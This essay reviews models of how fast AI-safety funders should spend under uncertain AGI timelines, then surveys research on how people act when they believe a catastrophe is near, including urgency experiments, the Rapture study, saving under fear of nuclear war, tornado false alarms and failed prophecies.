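Cook and Corlouer also allowed for a late warning, after which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive and wants to spend all its remaining money. They guessed that it would manage to spend only 10% of that money in the six months available. Their main results assume no warning. Adding one raised *U* by 36% and also raised the best rate of spending before the warning. These findings are unreliable, because the equations use smaller exponents after the warning than before it. A smaller exponent lowers the result for sums above one unit of money but raises it for sums below one, so counting in billions instead of millions can reverse the comparison.

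They ran the model for three levels of difficulty and three median dates. The first figure in each cell below is roughly the best average annual spending from 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital. The second is the gain in *U* over spending a fixed 4% a year, the rate they projected for the field.

| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
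|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25%; gain 38% | 18%; gain 18% | 15%; gain 12% |
| 10% (medium) | 30%; gain 39% | 12%; gain 15% | 10%; gain 12% |
| 4% (hard) | 35%; gain 12% | 8%; gain 6% | 5–6.5%; gain 2% |

From this they tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that the field was then spending at most 3%. In most cases, the best schedule was 5–15% better than spending only what the investments earned. In their summary, they put the gain over the projected schedule at 15–50%, which is more than most of the table supports, although they described the table's figures as lower bounds.

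The bottom row, where the problem is hard, has both the fastest spending and the slowest. If AGI is probably close, the funder spends fast because savings have little time to grow. If AGI is probably far off, the funder starts on the flat lower part of the S-curve, where an extra dollar does little, and can save until it has enough to reach the steep part. A funder with a tenth of the money had the same reason to save.

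A better spending schedule can be worth as much as a larger fund. With the standard inputs, a 50% larger fund raised *U* by 22%, not much more than better scheduling did in several cells of the table.

A month after publication, Cook added a simulation that drew nearly all the inputs at random from plausible ranges. In it, the best fixed rate was only 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He called these results preliminary because he had run few samples. Still, they are more useful than the 35% figure to a funder who doesn't know which row or column of the table applies.

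Spending 5% a year is high for wealthy people but normal for a foundation. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the political theorist Rob Reich estimated that wealthy people give 1–1.5% a year. US private foundations have to pay out 5%.

### What a wrong date costs

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the same model to estimate what a funder loses by planning around the wrong forecast. He compared two AGI forecasts, one with a median of 2027 and one from the forecasting site Metaculus with a median of 2039. He found the best spending schedule for each forecast and tested it under the other.

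If the early forecast was right, the schedule designed for it gave a *U* of 0.213, 20% higher than the 0.178 from the schedule designed for the later dates. If the later forecast was right, the schedule designed for it gave 0.172, 35% higher than the 0.127 from the schedule designed for the early dates. Wrongly expecting AGI soon therefore reduced *U* more than wrongly expecting it late.

Cook's summary reverses this, giving a gain of 40% for a funder who moves from near-certainty in the later dates to the early ones, and 20% for the opposite move. But Cook also writes in his analysis that the largest gains were available to people who were mistakenly confident in early dates, so the summary has probably swapped the two directions.

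The asymmetry makes sense given the inputs. A funder that wrongly expects AGI in 2027 spends most of its capital in the first few years and loses the growth on it. The influence it bought also fades at 25% a year, so less than 2% remains after sixteen years. A funder that wrongly expects AGI in 2039 spends too slowly, but it still spends something every year, and each year's first dollars achieve the most. With an exponent of 0.3, spending 12% of a fund buys about three-quarters as much research that year as spending 30%.

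The gap was wider in a second model, which applies better to teams and individuals. They can build up skills, staff and trust, or draw them down in a burst of direct work. In this model, correcting a mistaken belief in late dates gained 18%, while correcting a mistaken belief in early dates gained 45%. Capacity grows faster than money here, so using it up early forfeits more growth.

Funders gained very little from changing their schedules after a small change in belief, such as a move from 40% to 60% confidence in the early forecast, because, as in the two-date example, plans close to the best one do almost as well. More work on forecasting is therefore most useful to funders who are nearly certain of one view and might turn out to be wrong. Cook singled out those already convinced of early dates, especially if they were giving up growth to act now.

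### Why Dickens's rates are lower

Michael Dickens, who writes about the timing of donations, had reached much lower spending rates a year before Cook and Corlouer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021) describes a model in which all donors act together and decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research. Nobody knows when AGI will come or how much research it will take to make it safe. Humanity survives if the donors have paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, and everyone dies if they haven't.

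With a median date of around 2050, the best spending rate peaked at 3% a year. With a median a century away, the best rate was zero for fifty years and then about 1%. Even with a median only ten years away, it was 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% after that. Cook and Corlouer's rates for a median eight years away were five to seven times as high.

Much of the difference comes from how the models value unspent money. Dickens assumed that donors who survive can still do good with whatever they have left, and he valued the outcome at the logarithm of that sum. Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about the chance of success, so leftover money has no value. An earlier draft of Dickens's model also counted only the chance of success, and its best plan used a much larger share of the budget each decade, in some conditions all of it at once. Dickens changed the model because he thought that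 donors with nothing else to buy would obviously spend a lot on safety. He wanted to see whether an earlier date would still call for faster spending if donors had another use for their money, and it did.

William Kiely, a commenter, objected that if safe AGI leads to an astronomically good future, the donors' remaining money hardly affects its value, so they should maximize the chance of getting there. Dickens replied that he had no firm view of what the world would be like after AGI. The logarithm is also an awkward choice when extinction counts as zero, because the answer then depends on the unit of money. For example, when money is counted in dollars, donors with $4 billion should spend half of it if that raises their chance of survival by more than about 3% of its current value, but when it is counted in millions of dollars, the threshold is about 9%.

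The models also differ on sudden bursts of spending. Dickens assumed that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, so donors lose nothing by waiting and then spending a lot at once. In Cook and Corlouer's equation for research, spreading a sum evenly over ten years buys five times as much new research as spending it all in one year, which is a strong reason to start early. When a commenter asked about labour instead of money, Dickens ran his model with a 20% annual return on recruiting and training and a median date of 2050, and the best plan was to do nothing but recruit and train until 2050. Cook and Corlouer also started with 20% growth, but their funder begins spending immediately.

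Dickens returned to the question in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026), when he had to decide how fast to give away a charitable fund of his own. He assumed that his money would stop mattering once AI transformed the world, and that if he knew the date, he would give an equal amount each year until then. If the date were equally likely to be five or ten years away, he would spread half the fund over five years and the other half over ten. He would then give 10% + 5% = 15% of the original fund in each of the first five years, and 5% in each of the next five if AI hadn't yet transformed the world.

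With a full distribution and a median of seven years, the rule implied giving around 20% of the fund in the first year and less later. A donor who treated seven years as a fixed date would give only 14% a year. Uncertainty raises early giving because very near dates increase it by more than distant dates reduce it. But Dickens assumed equal annual giving instead of deriving it, and he left out investment returns. A commenter thought that AI-focused funds might return 50–100% a year, which would be a strong reason to wait. Dickens answered that he generally assumes 5% after inflation, and that a few years of spectacular returns are poor evidence that more will follow.

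### Donors who control only part of the money

The funder in Cook and Corlouer's model controls the whole field's budget, as do the donors in Dickens's 2021 model. A real donor has to guess how much others will spend, since a dollar given later achieves less if others are spending more by then. In *Giving now vs. later for existential risk*, Dickens (2020) found that waiting looked better in the simplest model, where nobody else spends anything and the movement doesn't grow. Adding outside spending or growth to the model favoured giving now.

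In a 2026 dispute about how fast large donors should give, MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give away 5% of its budget before the end of 2029, because investments in AI could grow very quickly and AI systems might later do the work better than people. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence*, a reply from people who had read the draft, put the figure at 30–50%. It pointed out that many future donors already hold their wealth in AI companies, so their money will grow just as fast. In its example, a donor who gives $1 billion now supplies half of that year's funding. If she waits until her money has grown tenfold, the other donors' money will have grown tenfold too, and her $10 billion will be 1% of the total.

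That comparison assumes that a donor's impact depends only on her share of the total, and that other donors will give their money instead of keeping it invested. Cook and Corlouer thought the biggest weakness of their model was its poor treatment of research funded by others, particularly for readers who expect AGI late.

### Money that charities cannot use yet

In both models with research equations, a grant turns into research immediately. In practice, somebody first has to find a project, check it and hire people. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, said that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that if the job went unfilled, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. A commenter doubted this and named five organisations that he thought could each use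 another $10 million. The reply was that some of them could do useful work with more money, but not useful enough to meet the funder's standard, and that others were waiting for somebody to have time to assess them.

Such shortages may make a rate of 35% impossible whatever the forecast. They can also make saving less attractive. Suppose charities can use only $30 million of the foundation's $100 million today, and can at most triple that amount over the next ten years. The foundation saves the other $70 million, which grows to $140 million in that time, but the charities can use only $90 million of it. The remaining $50 million would go unused, and the foundation would have done better to spend some of it earlier to help the charities grow. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) similarly argues for giving early, because new organisations need years to train people and earn policymakers' trust.

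Cook and Corlouer accepted that funders were short of good projects and people to vet them, and that early grants could ease the shortage. Their model can't represent this effect, because its returns to spending stay the same over time.

### Guessed inputs and newer spending figures

The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". His 90% ranges were wide: $1–15 billion for the starting money, 5–40% for its initial growth rate, and 0.1–0.6 for the research exponent. He had based the $4 billion starting figure on an estimate of $32.3 billion for the whole effective altruism community, of which $17 billion was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed the month after Cook and Corlouer published, which made the starting figure wrong.

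The exact rates therefore deserve little weight. The conclusion that earlier dates call for faster spending is better supported, because Dickens also reached it with a different goal and a different treatment of research.

The estimate that the field was spending at most 3% is also out of date. It relied partly on spending in 2021, when Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, spent $80 million on AI risk. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026.

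The spending rate depends on the capital available. Forbes India's *Change agents* put the personal fortune of Coefficient Giving's main funders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, at about $11 billion, with roughly $10 billion more in their foundation. A billion dollars is about 5% of that total, but the couple also give to global health and other causes. If they reserve a sixth of the total for AI, as Cook and Corlouer assumed in 2022, the rate is about 29%.

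In 2022, Cook could advise funders to spend more whatever date they expected, because they were spending well below the best rate even for the later forecast. That advice might still hold for a funder with a spending rate of 5%. A rate of 29% would be about right for a median date eight years away, but much too fast for one eighteen years away.

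## Experiments and surveys on people who think time is short

Cook's and Dickens's models assume a funder who considers every possible date of the catastrophe before spending anything. People may respond to a near date in ways that would not be optimal under any such model. Psychologists and economists have tested this, mostly with small sums of money, games and telephone surveys.

### Choosing the task that expires sooner

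People often have good reasons to do an urgent task first. It may be easier, its reward may come sooner, or there may be time for the important task afterwards. Meng Zhu, a marketing professor at Johns Hopkins University, ran five experiments with Yang Yang and Christopher Hsee to test whether people would still choose the urgent task without any of these advantages (*The Mere Urgency Effect*, 2018).

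In one experiment, participants could reverse strings of letters for either 12 or 16 cents. The 12-cent option had no advantage to make up for the lower pay. Some participants had 50 minutes to complete the 12-cent task, and others had only five, which was still more than they needed. Williams reports in *Why we prioritise urgency over importance* that 13.9% of the people with the long deadline chose the lower pay, compared with 35.3% of those with the short one. In another test, the shares were 7.3% and 48.1%.

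The task with the short deadline paid only four cents less, and most people still chose the better-paid one. The effect also appeared with larger sums. Government Executive (2018) described a version in which participants chose a three-minute task that paid a $20 gift card over one that paid $25 because the $20 task had the shorter deadline.

The likely explanation is that a deadline draws attention away from the reward. Participants with the short deadline were more likely to mention the time limit when describing their thinking. *People tend to choose impractical and ineffective approaches to tasks and deadlines* (Ercolano, 2018) reports that the effect was stronger among people who saw themselves as busy, and weaker when the experimenters reminded participants of the payoffs as they chose.

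A more complicated task produced the opposite mistake. In *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance*, Wu (2024) gave participants lists of tasks with different deadlines and point values, and paid them a bonus of up to $1 for the points they earned. They couldn't finish every task, and they tended to favor the valuable ones and miss too many deadlines, which lowered their scores. In the second of her two experiments, which had 483 participants, some people worked on tasks of equal length. The order in which they did them had an average correlation of 0.41 with the order by points, but only 0.09 with the order by deadline.

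Wu suggested that Zhu's participants may have cared less about importance because the two rewards were so similar. In her own game, some tasks were worth several times as many points as others, and no single deadline stood out. Her first experiment also compared people who planned the whole order in advance with people who picked one task at a time. The planners came close to the best possible score.

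An organisation that ranks its projects once a year is much like Wu's planners. If it writes down what each project should achieve, it also has the reminder that weakened Zhu's effect. But an annual plan doesn't decide what each employee does each day, such as whether to answer a journalist who wants a comment by noon or work on a research report with no due date. If Zhu is right about busy people, a small team that believes it has two years left may be especially likely to answer the journalist.

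### Borrowing from later rounds

A person who expects a catastrophe soon also has less time in total. Collins's *Scarcity* reviews experiments by Shah and colleagues on what people do when they have too little of something. In one, 68 people played a video game firing a slingshot at targets. "Poor" players had 30 shots, or three per level, and "rich" players had 150. The poor players aimed more carefully. Among players who couldn't borrow shots, the poor earned 2.31 points per shot and the rich 1.67.

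Other participants could borrow shots from later levels, losing two future shots for each one they borrowed. Poor players borrowed 24% of their total budget, and rich players borrowed 2%. The option to borrow lowered the poor players' scores considerably but had little effect on the rich players' scores.

The researchers found the same thing when they made time scarce instead. In a quiz game, 143 people had either 300 or 1,000 seconds to spend across all the rounds. When they could borrow time, the poor players borrowed 22% of their budget and the rich players 8%. The poor players again did best when they couldn't borrow. In another quiz experiment, some players could see the next question while they worked on the current one. The preview helped the rich players but not the poor ones, who were apparently too absorbed in the current question to use it.

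Someone who thinks there are three years left may likewise do this month's work unusually well and neglect next year's. She might skip training, use up her colleagues' goodwill or work until she is ill. In the game, borrowing from later rounds was clearly a mistake because those rounds always came. If she is right that the catastrophe will arrive in three years, she may never face some of the consequences of her choices. So the experiments can't establish that she is sacrificing too much of the future, only that people who feel short of time may do so even when they know they will have to make up for it later.

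Some of this research has failed to replicate. In the first of the original experiments, 60 people played a word game with either 84 guesses (the "poor" players) or 280, then took an attention test. The poor players had made fewer guesses but scored worse, with about 45 correct answers out of 80 compared with 53 for the others. Shah and colleagues inferred that the poor players had concentrated harder and worn themselves out. Collins reports that Camerer and colleagues repeated this experiment in 2018 and found no effect, which led the original researchers to rerun all their experiments.

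That failure counts against the claim about fatigue more than the one about borrowing, which came from the other experiments. Antonoplis and Chen cite both the original paper and a 2018 paper by Shah and colleagues as evidence that people overborrow when they are short of time or goods. This evidence would be more convincing if the second paper had come from a different group. A related study reported that conflicting goals make people feel pressed for time. FORRT's *Pressed for Time?*, an entry in a database of replications, records that a 2025 attempt to repeat that study failed and that the averages did not even follow the original pattern.

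Critics also doubted that the games had much to do with real life. Bower reported in *Too little money, too much borrowing* that some researchers found the theory vague and far from ready to guide policy.

Organisations can forbid the kind of borrowing that hurt the poor players, as the games' no-borrowing condition did. A charity's board can refuse to let the director spend next year's reserve, and an employer can make people take their holidays. These rules are less likely to survive if the board shares the director's belief that next year hardly matters.

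### Setting a deadline for other people

Managers and campaigners often announce a date because they think it will prompt people to act. The best-known experiment supporting this, by Ariely and Wertenbroch in 2002, seemed to show that people procrastinated less when the experimenters gave them evenly spaced deadlines. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, repeated the experiment with adult students at a large US public university. Changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on all three measures of performance.

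A distant deadline may do some harm, though. Zhu and a different pair of co-authors found that people judged a task to be harder when its deadline was further away, even if the date had nothing to do with the work. In three experiments, on tasks such as planning for retirement or organising a party, people with later deadlines committed more time and money. The researchers argued that people may also put the task off or give up because they think it requires more than they can spare. Zhu therefore suggested that a shorter deadline might be better when an assignment comes with a budget.

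In two further experiments, the effect was smaller when the task was well defined or when people had done similar work before. A dam engineer who has built several spillways should therefore be less susceptible than a committee drafting its first plan for a threat that nobody has faced. Organisations can hire such an engineer, but for many catastrophes no one has equivalent experience.

People may also draw conclusions from the absence of a deadline. *Save More Today or Tomorrow* (Reiff, Dai and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment with 5,196 people in which offering a choice between saving more now and committing to do so later reduced saving. Reiff and colleagues think people took the offer of a later start as a sign that saving more wasn't urgent. Trustees might react similarly if their staff presented "start the spillway now" and "start it next year" as equally acceptable options.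 But unlike someone who receives a letter about her savings, the trustees can ask the staff which option they recommend.

Deadlines can also put people off. Online shops sometimes make offers that expire before customers can compare prices. Customers might be expected to accept too many of these, because they would regret turning down one that proved to be the best available. Sugden, Wang and Zizzo (2019), in *Take it or leave it*, tested this by showing people a series of prices, some of them time-limited. According to LSE's *Shoppers under pressure shun time-limited offers*, people avoided the time-limited ones.

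The savers and shoppers either had a deadline for deciding or were free to wait, but nobody told them that something terrible would happen on a given date. A campaign that announces such a date also needs its audience to believe it. If people suspect that the campaigners picked the date to pressure them, they may react more like the shoppers than the savers.

### Two weeks before the Rapture

It is hard to find people who are certain that a catastrophe will happen on a particular day, and harder to test whether they mean it. Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) had a rare chance to do both in *The Economics of Faith*. Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster, had predicted that on May 21, 2011, God would take the saved to heaven and leave everyone else to suffer on Earth for five months, until it was destroyed. If he was right, money would be worthless to both groups after May 21.

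The researchers set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California, on May 8 and 15. As a comparison group, they recruited Seventh-day Adventists at a church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect Christ to return soon but hold that nobody can know the date. After exclusions, the final sample included 23 members of Camping's Family Radio network and 29 Adventists.

Each participant saw 50 amounts of money, from $1 to $500, and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day. The researchers then tossed coins to decide whether the participant's choices would count. If they did, the researchers drew one of the 50 amounts at random. Participants who had circled it received a cheque for that amount, dated four weeks ahead, and the others received a $5 cheque they could cash at once. People who misstated their preferences therefore risked getting the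 option they liked less.

The smallest amount a person circles, to be paid in four weeks instead of $5 now, gives an estimate of how likely he thinks it is that money will be worthless by then. Someone who is otherwise indifferent between money now and money later, and doesn't mind risk, should want at least $10 if he gives the prophecy a 50% chance and at least $25 if he gives it an 80% chance.

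The median Adventist would give up $5 that day for $7 later. All but one of the Family Radio members preferred the $5 to any later sum on offer, including $500, and the exception would wait for $200. If those who turned down $500 were about as impatient as the Adventists, they must have thought the prophecy at least 98.6% likely. Nearly all the Family Radio members also said in the questionnaire that they were certain of it. Their choices were private and could cost them money, so their stated certainty was probably sincere.

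For some participants the choice had a 50% chance of counting, and for others only 6%. The higher chance made it more expensive to act on a false belief, but it didn't noticeably change their answers. With only 23 believers, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The researchers also wondered whether people who turned down $500 would have turned down $5 million, but research ethics rules kept them from offering larger sums.

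About half the people who considered taking part declined after reading the consent form, and some objected that the study resembled gambling or that they shouldn't work on the Sabbath. Augenblick and colleagues thought these were probably the stricter believers, so their absence is unlikely to have made the group look more convinced than it was. But everyone in the Family Radio group had come to hear Camping in person, and the network's ordinary listeners may have been less sure.

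The experiment shows that some people will make costly choices because they believe the world will end on a particular date. It provides much less information about people who think a catastrophe is merely quite likely. By the same arithmetic, a patient person who gave the prophecy a 30% chance would have asked for just over $7. The median Adventist asked for about as much out of ordinary impatience, so the experiment could hardly have distinguished the two.

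The stakes were also small, though several participants said they were making larger decisions because of the prophecy. News reports described believers emptying their bank accounts or closing their businesses.

Family Radio, one of the largest Christian broadcasters in the United States, behaved much as its members did. It spent tens of millions of dollars promoting the prophecy, including on 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries. Camping, who made the prophecy, was also the organisation's president and co-founder. A board might prevent such spending by challenging the forecast, but it is less likely to do so when the forecaster runs the organisation.

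### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

A threat can make people plan less far ahead even if nobody predicts a date for it. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 2% chance each year of a nuclear war that would kill her or make her savings worthless. The chance of no such war over thirty years is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. Money she saves for retirement would then have about a 45% chance of being useless to her, which is a good reason to spend more of it now.

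*Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986) tested whether the perceived threat of nuclear war affected saving in the postwar United States by adding measures of that threat to a standard statistical model of saving. A later study, *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared twenty rich countries using Gallup surveys from 1981–84. After adjusting for other influences on saving, it found that the net private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower where 10% more of the population thought a world war was likely.

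That drop is suspiciously large. If ten people in every hundred became afraid and nobody else changed their behaviour, those ten would have to cut their saving by an average of 41% of their income to produce it, which few households could do. The survey answers may have reflected a wider anxiety that also affected people who didn't call war likely. Or the more fearful countries may have differed in some other way that the adjustments missed, which is easy to imagine with only twenty countries.

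Data on individuals avoid some of these problems. Russett and Slemrod's *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who feared nuclear war more were less likely to be saving and more likely to be drawing down their savings. They also planned to save less. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

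This is a correlation, and researchers can't randomly assign people to fear nuclear war for several years. Some people may be gloomy about both the world and their finances for reasons that a telephone survey doesn't pick up. But the link appeared among individuals as well as between countries, and Russett and Slemrod thought it broadly fit the evidence on changes in saving over time.

It is less clear whether organisations also save less when their leaders are afraid. Private saving includes profits that companies retain, so company decisions may explain part of the difference between countries, but the totals combine them with household decisions. Many organisations also have less freedom than households to cut their saving. For example, a pension fund has to keep enough money to pay its members in thirty years, even if every trustee expects a war before then.

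People who expect transformative AI soon have a less straightforward choice about saving than people who fear a nuclear war. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has a reason to spend her money now. Someone who expects it to take her job has a reason to save more, and someone who thinks it will make investors rich may want to buy shares. Two people with the same timeline could therefore do opposite things with their money, so researchers surveying them would have to ask what they think AI will do as well as when they think it will arrive.

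## What happens to trust and effort after a warning fails

Warnings that come true one time in fifty can be worth heeding, but people benefit only if they keep acting on them despite the forty-nine false alarms. Many emergency planners fear that people will stop responding. They call this the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable of a shepherd boy who raises so many false alarms that nobody comes when a real wolf attacks. If the effect is strong, a failed forecast both wastes effort and weakens the response to the next one.

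### The effect in the laboratory

In early experiments described in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. The second threat tended to frighten them less. But people can feel calm and still take shelter, so a drop in fear doesn't prove that they would ignore the next warning.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, measured decisions as well as trust. Students played the manager of a road-maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Each night they saw a temperature forecast and chose whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000, so salting saved money on average whenever the chance of a freeze was above 20%. Most of the players also got advice from a computer program, which recommended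 salting when the chance of a freeze reached 10, 20, 30 or 40%, depending on the player. Half of the advised players also saw the probability of a freeze.

| Program recommends salt from | Recommendations that were false alarms | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Trust, from 1 to 6 (advice only) | Trust (advice and probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
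| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

Players generally trusted the program less when it gave more false alarms. But they followed its advice most closely at the two middle settings and less closely at both extremes, perhaps because the least cautious program missed so many freezes. A forecaster worried about crying wolf might move from the 20% setting to the 30% setting, but that change made no measurable difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions.

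Showing people the probability helped more. At the 20% setting, it cut the expected cost of their decisions from about $1,050 a night to $991, compared with $920 for optimal decisions. But the false-alarm shares in this experiment ranged only from 53% to 68%, so people might have trusted a program that was nearly always right much more than any tested here.

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, an experiment with a similar game, also found that probabilities were better than flat recommendations at getting people to take a precaution. A flat recommendation sounds certain, so people lose faith in it when it proves wrong. Giving people both kept most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the program chose its recommendations, without giving the probabilities, barely helped.

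### Tornado and hurricane warnings

About three-quarters of tornado warnings from the US National Weather Service are false alarms. The share varies by place, so researchers can look for a cry-wolf effect among people whose lives are at stake.

The best-known evidence that false alarms make people less likely to heed later warnings comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which analysed American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%. But the study counted casualties and did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning. Places where tornadoes are hard to predict may also be more dangerous for reasons the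 model left out.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 households within about a month of 17 tornadoes or warnings between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done. Each additional ten percentage points in a county's false-alarm share was associated with about 18% lower odds that a respondent had taken any protective action. The odds of sheltering instead of doing nothing were about 39% lower. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about this result, and only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part.

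Four years later, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no such link in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which used four online surveys of about 4,000 people in twelve southeastern states. Neither the share of false alarms in a respondent's county nor the number of warnings there predicted whether that person had taken protective action. The samples were large enough to detect an effect of the size that Trainor and colleagues reported, so the disagreement is unlikely to be due to chance.

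Following a hurricane warning takes more effort, because people may have to leave home for days. In 1996, the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for Hurricane Bertha and, later that year, Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed residents within two weeks of Fran and found that 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, even though Bertha had been a false alarm for them (Dow 1998, *Crying Wolf*).

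Fran was the stronger storm, so more people might have left if Bertha had never happened. But the residents' explanations make a large cry-wolf effect unlikely. About three-quarters made the same choice in both storms. Of the 21% who said they would stay for the next hurricane, most had already stayed for both, and only a few mentioned false alarms. Their most common reason was that they thought their homes were safe.

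Residents may have lost more trust in officials than in the warnings. Only 6–8% of residents named the governor's office as their most reliable source, compared with 15–18% for the Weather Channel. Dow thought officials had lost credibility, but she had no figures from before Hurricane Bertha to compare with these.

### Why the results differ

People don't know how often warnings fail. Respondents to Lim and colleagues' surveys estimated, on average, that 39% of warnings in their area were false alarms, when the true average for their counties was about 87%. Their estimates did not correlate with the actual shares in their counties. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although in most of their areas more than half of warnings were false alarms.

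It is therefore odd that the true share of false alarms predicted behaviour in that survey while respondents' own impressions did not. People may pick up habits from neighbours or local broadcasters without forming a view of how common false alarms are. Or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way, such as having weaker storms that give people less reason to shelter. Studies also disagree about the effect of these impressions. Lim and colleagues found that people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to take shelter or gather supplies, but they cite a 2017 study by Jauernic and van den Broeke that found the reverse.

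The public also doesn't define false alarms as forecasters do. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% of people described a reasonable warning about a storm that then changed course or weakened. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and a few of them mentioned lies. When a warning fails, forecasters probably lose more trust among people who hold the second view.

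Explaining why a warning was false might move people from one view to the other, but we can't learn much about this from field studies, because the National Weather Service has no procedure for telling the public that a warning was false or why. Research on car warning systems offers a little support. Cotté, Meyer and Coughlin (2001) linked drivers' tolerance of false alarms to their ability to see what had triggered the alarms.

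How much people lose by acting on a false alarm probably matters as well. Going down to a basement takes a few minutes, and people who do so unnecessarily may feel good afterward. Lim and colleagues found that respondents felt much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, though 38% said they would second-guess them. Someone who abandons a degree or spends her savings because of a forecast loses far more. None of these studies measured what people do after a false alarm that led to such large losses.

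Forecasters have acted on the belief that false alarms do harm. In 2017, The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that they had raised their threshold for issuing tornado warnings, which reduced false alarms but meant missing more tornadoes. Simmons saw merit in the change. LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment suggests that adding probabilities to warnings would do more good than a small change of threshold, and would not require forecasters to withhold warnings about storms they think might be deadly.

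### Climate predictions that have expired

People who live with tornado warnings also see some of them come true, but Rode and Fischbeck (2021) pointed out in *Apocalypse now?* that apocalyptic forecasts have no prior history and that people can only ever observe them failing.

Rode and Fischbeck gathered 79 forecasts that climate change would cause an apocalypse, the oldest from 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed, and all 48 forecasts were wrong. Michie (2021), in *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts*, quotes Fischbeck's complaint that many of the forecasts included no uncertainty about the date.

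Many of the 48 failed predictions presumably concerned the same few dangers over overlapping years, so they amount to far fewer than 48 separate tests. If they had been independent, they would be strong evidence against even cautious forecasters. Had forecasters given each catastrophe only a 10% chance, the probability that none of the 48 would happen would be less than 1%. The failures are also weak evidence about ordinary climate science, which makes many predictions that aren't apocalyptic.

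The forecasts that reach the public are probably worse than those experts produce. Rode and Fischbeck found that apocalyptic forecasts had a smaller presence online if they mentioned uncertainty, and that scientists mentioned it far more often than other people did. The most widely repeated warnings therefore tend to come from the people who will look most foolish when the date passes. Rode and Fischbeck advised scientists to make smaller, shorter-term predictions regularly, so that people can judge their accuracy before deciding whether to believe the big ones. The advice is sensible, but counting failed predictions can't establish how much they reduced trust, or whether following the advice would restore it.

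### What believers do after the date passes

A failed forecast may also change how the forecasters themselves spend their effort. *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is about Dorothy Martin's flood prophecy. It argues that people who have given up a great deal for a belief, and who have fellow believers to support them, will respond to its failure by trying harder to convert others. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. If the book is right, a campaign whose date has passed would put more work into recruiting when it ought to be reconsidering its plans.

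The main evidence in *When Prophecy Fails* was that Martin's group turned away most reporters before the flood was due, then telephoned them afterwards to announce that God had called it off because the group's members had spread so much light.

Kelly found that the group had been recruiting all along. Charles Laughead, a physician and Martin's leading follower, published her prophecy in a magazine that autumn and announced a forthcoming book of her teachings. The researchers' own notes record Martin describing her job until the cataclysm as gathering recruits. The researchers also counted similar events differently depending on the date. In early December, Martin and another member spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and their book treats this as part of a period with little recruiting. But it cites her hour-and-a-half lecture to an air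 force sergeant on December 18 as an example of the group's new zeal.

The researchers also helped create the behaviour they described. Martin's followers took Riecken, one of the researchers, for a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. When the flying saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain why and walked out. She wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after he had come back and said his doubts were gone.

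Studies of other groups mostly agree with Kelly about recruiting. He cites research on a Pentecostal group that did not start seeking converts after its prophecy failed, a Baha'i group that lost members and enthusiasm, and Jehovah's Witnesses, who recruited less successfully after failed dates. Scholars disagree more about whether groups survive a failed prophecy. Two influential reviews, by Melton and by Dawson, concluded that they usually do. Kelly replied that of Melton's five examples, two fell apart immediately, one lost many members, and the fate of another cannot be verified.

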